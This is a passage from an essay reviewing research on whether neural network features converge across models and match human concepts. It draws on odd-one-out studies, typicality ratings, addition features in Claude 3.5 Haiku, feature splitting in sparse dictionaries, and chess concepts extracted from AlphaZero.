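DINOv2, the vision model in many of these comparisons, learned from pictures without captions or labels, so captions in its own training data can't explain its broad agreement with language models. But people took the photographs and chose the subjects, so the agreement may still partly reflect human choices.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins and found that their representations became more alike as the models improved. This is good evidence that networks can converge without learning from captions or everyday photographs. However, scientists still chose what to include in the data, and agreement between the models doesn't show that they use a chemist's concepts.

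*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied networks that learn to predict what happens next in simulated tasks, such as moving a rope or navigating a maze. The networks started with different image networks and became more alike during training, but a gap remained between convolutional networks and transformers. Both the task and the network's design seem to affect how similar the networks become.

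A stronger test would be to train networks of several designs on recordings that nobody had framed or selected, such as years of data from fixed sonar and infrared sensors. If their features matched those of language models for things that appear in both kinds of training data, human categories in the data could not be the main reason for the match.

### From shared features to human concepts

The world could explain why networks learn similar features without those features being human concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence alone can't establish what a representation stands for. For example, if every snowplough network learned a feature for loose material on a road, it would still be wrong to call that feature "snow", because it would cover other loose material too.

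People live in the same world but don't all form the same concepts. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, even though human brains are far more alike than a brain and an AI system are likely to be. A network could represent family relationships accurately without a feature that matches either the English "brother" or the Korean "oppa" (a woman's older brother).

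## Do the features draw the same boundaries as human concepts?

A unit can respond to the same things in every language and in pictures but still group them in a way people normally wouldn't. The snowplough network, for example, has a unit for snow, sand and gravel lying on a road. To compare boundaries, researchers have to look at how people and models group many different things. Models match people fairly well on broad categories such as animals, food and vehicles, but much less on finer details, such as which properties of an object count most or which birds are typical. Some language model features fit no everyday concept, although people can understand them.

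### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. There is no correct answer, so the choice reveals which properties the person relied on. The third object affects whether the other two seem alike. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that a tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine.

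Most of these studies use THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. One can choose three of these in about 1.06 billion ways, so researchers collect a small fraction of the possible choices and use them to estimate the rest. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the usual method. Each object has a list of numbers that describes it, the similarity between lists explains people's choices, and the choices are partly random. The probability that someone treats objects $i$ and $j$ as the most similar pair, and so rejects $k$, is then

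$$P(\text{reject } k)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

where $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the lists for the three objects. None of the numbers may be negative, and a sparsity penalty keeps most of them near zero.

In an invented example with two dimensions, food and drink, a tomato is (2, 0), milk and wine are both (1, 2), and a table is (0, 0). When people compare the tomato, milk and table, the tomato and milk score 2 as a pair and the other pairs score 0, so the formula predicts that 79% of people will choose the table as the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, the tomato scores 2 with each drink and the two drinks score 5 with each other, so the formula predicts that 91% will choose the tomato.

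In a real study, the fitting procedure finds the dimensions, and the researchers then name each one by looking at the objects with the highest values. A model can do the same task, so they get one set of dimensions for people and another for the model. These dimensions are much broader than most dictionary features, so researchers can't use them to test whether a feature as narrow as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge has the right boundary.

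### Red things and livestock

Two studies published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 applied this method to models. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices each from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now old models, the same number as from people. People and Gemini saw photographs, while ChatGPT received the objects' names and short descriptions.

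| | People | Gemini | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New choices that the dimensions predicted correctly | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Best possible, given how consistent the answers were | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Objects sorted into the right one of 18 categories | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| Dimensions that were easy to interpret, out of 66 | 62 | 57 | 60 |
| Dimensions with a correlation above 0.4 with a human one | – | 42 | 31 |
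| Dimensions needed per object | 7–13 | 2–10 | 3–8 |

A correlation of 0.4 is a lenient standard, since two dimensions correlated at that level share only 16% of their variance. Du and colleagues also kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier work had found 66 for people, so the equal number is not evidence that the models have as many dimensions as people.

Only people had dimensions for white, red and black, and for some shapes, such as tubes, while only the models had dimensions for livestock, headwear, vegetables and frozen treats. In one case people rejected an object because of its colour, while ChatGPT's choice depended on whether the objects were protective. This may be because ChatGPT was given descriptions of the objects, which needn't mention colour. But Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black, although it did have one for roundness.

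The livestock dimension is weaker evidence of a different concept because, as Du and colleagues note, people can tell livestock from wild animals and may just treat both as animals in this task. Gemini also merged two human dimensions, "animal-related" and "disgusting", into one for insects. In both cases, people and models differ in how finely they divide things up, which depends partly on how many dimensions the researchers keep.

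Word ratings provide further evidence of the gap in sensory properties. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of language models. The models' ratings matched people's well on properties that have little to do with the senses, less well on sensory properties, and worst on properties that involve movement.

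### The same choice for different reasons

Du and colleagues used the models' answers because they didn't have access to either model's activations. A model's answers may match human judgments more closely than its activations do. For Qwen2-VL 7B, an open vision-language model, the similarities implied by its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for activations at the end of its image network. The language model that comes after the image network may account for the difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, which only reads text, the correlations were almost the same (0.51 for answers and 0.49 for activations).

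How closely a model's concepts appear to match people's can also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) asked people and GPT-3 to pick the odd one out, list objects' properties and rate pairs for similarity. People's answers to all three tasks implied much the same conceptual structure. GPT-3's were far less consistent, even though its odd-one-out choices alone looked very human. Newer models may be more consistent, but this result is a reason not to rely on a single task.

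For the other study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Florian Mahner and colleagues used the activations of VGG-16, an older network that classifies photographs, to calculate which of three pictures was least like the others. They found 70 dimensions from 20 million of these simulated choices, compared with 68 from 4.7 million human choices. The network's similarities between objects had a correlation of 0.55 with people's. The network relied much more on appearance than people did.

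One of the network's dimensions appeared to represent animals but also had high values for cages and mesh, presumably because photographs of animals often contain them. On many triplets, such a dimension would lead to the same choice as a real animal dimension, and the researchers found cases where the network and people chose the same object for different reasons. The two dimensions would differ on things that are associated with animals but aren't animals, such as an empty cage.

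In their 2026 study of 162 vision models, Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions most models share also agree better with people. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. People's agreement with one another sets a limit of about 68%, according to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), so even the more widely shared half closes only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and human agreement.

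Larger networks don't seem to close that gap by themselves. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a vision model's size and design had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and task mattered much more. The models represented food and animals well but not royal or sports-related objects. This makes sense if the models group objects mostly by appearance, since a crown and a throne are related by who uses them.

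However, a linear transformation fitted to one set of human judgements brought the models closer to people on two other sets as well. The networks must therefore have contained much of the relevant information but weighted it differently. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) trained vision models to follow human similarity judgements, which improved both their agreement with people and their performance on a range of other tasks. These networks can evidently learn human boundaries, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce them.

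### Robins and penguins

People sort things into categories and also consider some members more typical than others, such as a robin compared with a penguin among birds. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models represent typicality in the same way. They digitised the ratings from three classic psychology studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the vectors for the same words in more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

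The researchers first grouped the words by their vectors, without using the human categories. They then measured how well the groups matched those categories using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, did about as well as modern models. Broad human categories are therefore quite easy to learn from text, and finding them in a model is weak evidence about the depth of its concepts.

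Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings of how typical each item is. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. Among the examples they highlight, BERT had the highest, at 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

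The method may miss some of what the models represent, because the similarity between two vectors depends on everything in them, including how common or formal the words are. A model could represent typicality in one direction without changing the overall similarity much. Dictionary features would allow a more direct test. Templeton and colleagues suggested that a feature's strength might represent how central an example is. If so, a bird feature should be more active on robins than on penguins, and researchers could compare its activations with the same ratings.

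Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress information more efficiently than people but lose meaning in doing so. The evidence for this is weaker. Their score adds the complexity of a grouping to the distance between each item and the centre of its group. They measured those distances using the models' vectors, and they formed the models' groups with k-means, which chooses groups to make those same distances small. Human categories were therefore almost bound to score worse on distance, however people represent them.

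### Adding 6 and 9

The comparisons so far start from human categories and look for them in models. One can also start from a feature and ask whether it fits a human concept. A good example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model follows two paths at once:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features represent a number near 36, a number near 60 and a sum near 92.
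2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

Together they give 95. The researchers tested such features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature with exactly the boundary just described would be active on 200 of them. Few concepts can be checked this completely. Nobody can list every possible mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example.

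More surprisingly, the 6-and-9 feature was also active outside written sums. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and one had started at minute 6, so it would probably end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a table of a company's costs and in citations of academic journals, such as volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku gave the year as 1998.

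The feature is about as abstract as any in this field. Its activity doesn't depend on the topic or layout of the text, or on the nearby words when it is active in a citation, and it affects the answer. Arora and colleagues found the same kinds of addition features in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't an artefact of the transcoder. Yet it doesn't correspond to an everyday concept. Most people know that 6 and 9 make 15, but they wouldn't put a citation of *Polymer* in the same category as a table of star positions.

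Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic fits human concepts better than its computation does. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its output described the method people learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. This description leaves out the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic from texts by people, but acquired its method of doing arithmetic through a separate process.

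### How many features does San Francisco have?

Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones, also complicates any claim that a feature is a concept. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet's San Francisco feature split into features with directions close to the original one, some of which were for particular places, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio.

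People also use concepts at several levels, and Alcatraz is as good a concept as San Francisco. Splitting would do little harm if the larger dictionary kept the general feature and added the particular ones. Sometimes it doesn't. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) explains why by treating dictionary features as molecules that can combine several more basic features, or atoms. A family has a parent atom, such as San Francisco, and child atoms, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Its dictionary then goes through three stages:

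| Size of dictionary | What it learns | Is there a feature for the whole family? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | One molecule for the family | Yes |
| Medium | A molecule for each child together with its parent | No |
| Large | Each atom separately | Yes |

In the medium dictionary, a text about Alcatraz activates a single feature for "Alcatraz in San Francisco", which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two. No feature for San Francisco in general is then active. The paper reports this pattern for features of words that begin with "a". A sparsity penalty that is too strong can cause the same problem, so a larger dictionary helps only if researchers also relax the penalty enough.

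If the theory is right, splitting should eventually stop, and the remaining features would depend less on the researchers' choices. There is some evidence that larger dictionaries don't just produce narrower features. A dictionary of about 131,000 features had one for change that was active on many inputs where a related, mixed feature in a dictionary of about 4,000 was not active. But nobody knows how large a dictionary for a model like Sonnet would have to be for splitting to stop, and the atoms might not be human concepts.

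Splitting can also correct a feature that mixes unrelated meanings. In one dictionary, *MetaSAEs* (2026) found a feature active for both baked cookies and the cookies that websites store in a browser, and another active for both a sudden flash and Adobe's Flash software. The paper separated such senses by training the dictionary with a penalty on features that break down into others. The cookie feature had grouped things by an English word, as did one of LLaVA's features, which linked clouds in the sky with cloud computing.

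A researcher looking for a human concept can therefore try dictionaries of different sizes until one contains a feature that fits. Finding such a feature shows that the model's activations contain the concept in some form, but not that the model computes with the concept as a unit, because a dictionary of another size would have divided the same activations differently. The intervention on the journal citation is better evidence because it tested a prediction that the model would give a specific wrong year.

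### Concepts that need new words

If some features fit no existing concept, people could invent concepts to fit them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this is necessary. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and they treat interpretability as a communication problem. In their view, we need new words both for the machine concepts we want to learn and for the human concepts we want to teach models. A good new word is general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

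Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated their proposal by introducing one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both words work as controls, but people already had the concepts of length and variety. The demonstration therefore supports the easier half of the proposal, teaching human concepts to models. It doesn't show that a model had a concept people lacked, or that people could learn one.

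Chess provides better evidence of that. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing only against itself, so it had no human chess concepts to copy. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract new concepts from the network, along with positions that illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied such positions and got better at solving them. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people knew but is "not beyond human grasp".

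The grandmasters' results show that experts can learn something useful from a network's unfamiliar concepts, but it is less certain that they learned the same concepts. A player could solve more positions by learning a related idea that leads to the same moves, just as VGG-16's dimension for animals and cages often identifies animals correctly. The four grandmasters are also among the best players in the world, so they were the people most likely to succeed, and an amateur might learn nothing from the same positions.

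### Which version of the hope survives?

One hope is that features match concepts people already have, so that a researcher can give a feature a familiar name and rely on that name. A weaker hope is that people can learn what a feature represents, even if they had no concept for it before.

Defenders of *Zoom In* can fairly reply that the paper needed only the weaker version, since some of its neurons had confused the researchers at first. Freiesleben's definition is so easy to meet that the 6-and-9 feature became a human concept when Anthropic's researchers described it.

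The stronger claim, that features draw the same boundaries as human concepts, is wrong in general. It holds roughly for broad categories of common things, and some individual features come close to a familiar concept. But models and people weigh properties differently, models seem to have a poor sense of what is typical, and dictionaries contain features that merge or divide familiar concepts. Another objection is that names based on a feature's strong activations often don't fit its weak ones. Networks becoming more alike doesn't show that they match people, because even the most widely shared dimensions predict people's choices only modestly.

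The evidence so far supports the weaker version only for some features. The addition feature and the chess concepts fit it, but researchers selected those examples. People could find no pattern in most of the dimensions that were specific to one vision model. This is a serious problem for the weaker version but doesn't refute it, because the raters judged each dimension from a single set of pictures. That tests whether a pattern is obvious, not whether someone could learn it with practice.

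The weaker version also needs a stricter standard than whether people can learn to predict when a unit is active. Anyone can learn that a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and then predict its activations quite well, but they would have learned a list of things rather than a concept. Understanding a feature should also let a person predict what happens when researchers change it. The 6-and-9 feature meets this standard in the journal example, because anyone who understands it can work out that the answer should change from 1995 to 1998. Researchers could test a random sample of features by teaching people each one from examples and then asking them about near misses and interventions.

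Even if most features passed, the weaker version would take much more work to rely on, because people would have to learn new concepts instead of reading familiar names. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live features. At an hour each, one person would need about 6,000 years of full-time work to learn them all. Language models can write the descriptions, but Haiku's account of its own arithmetic shows that a clear explanation in familiar terms can be wrong.
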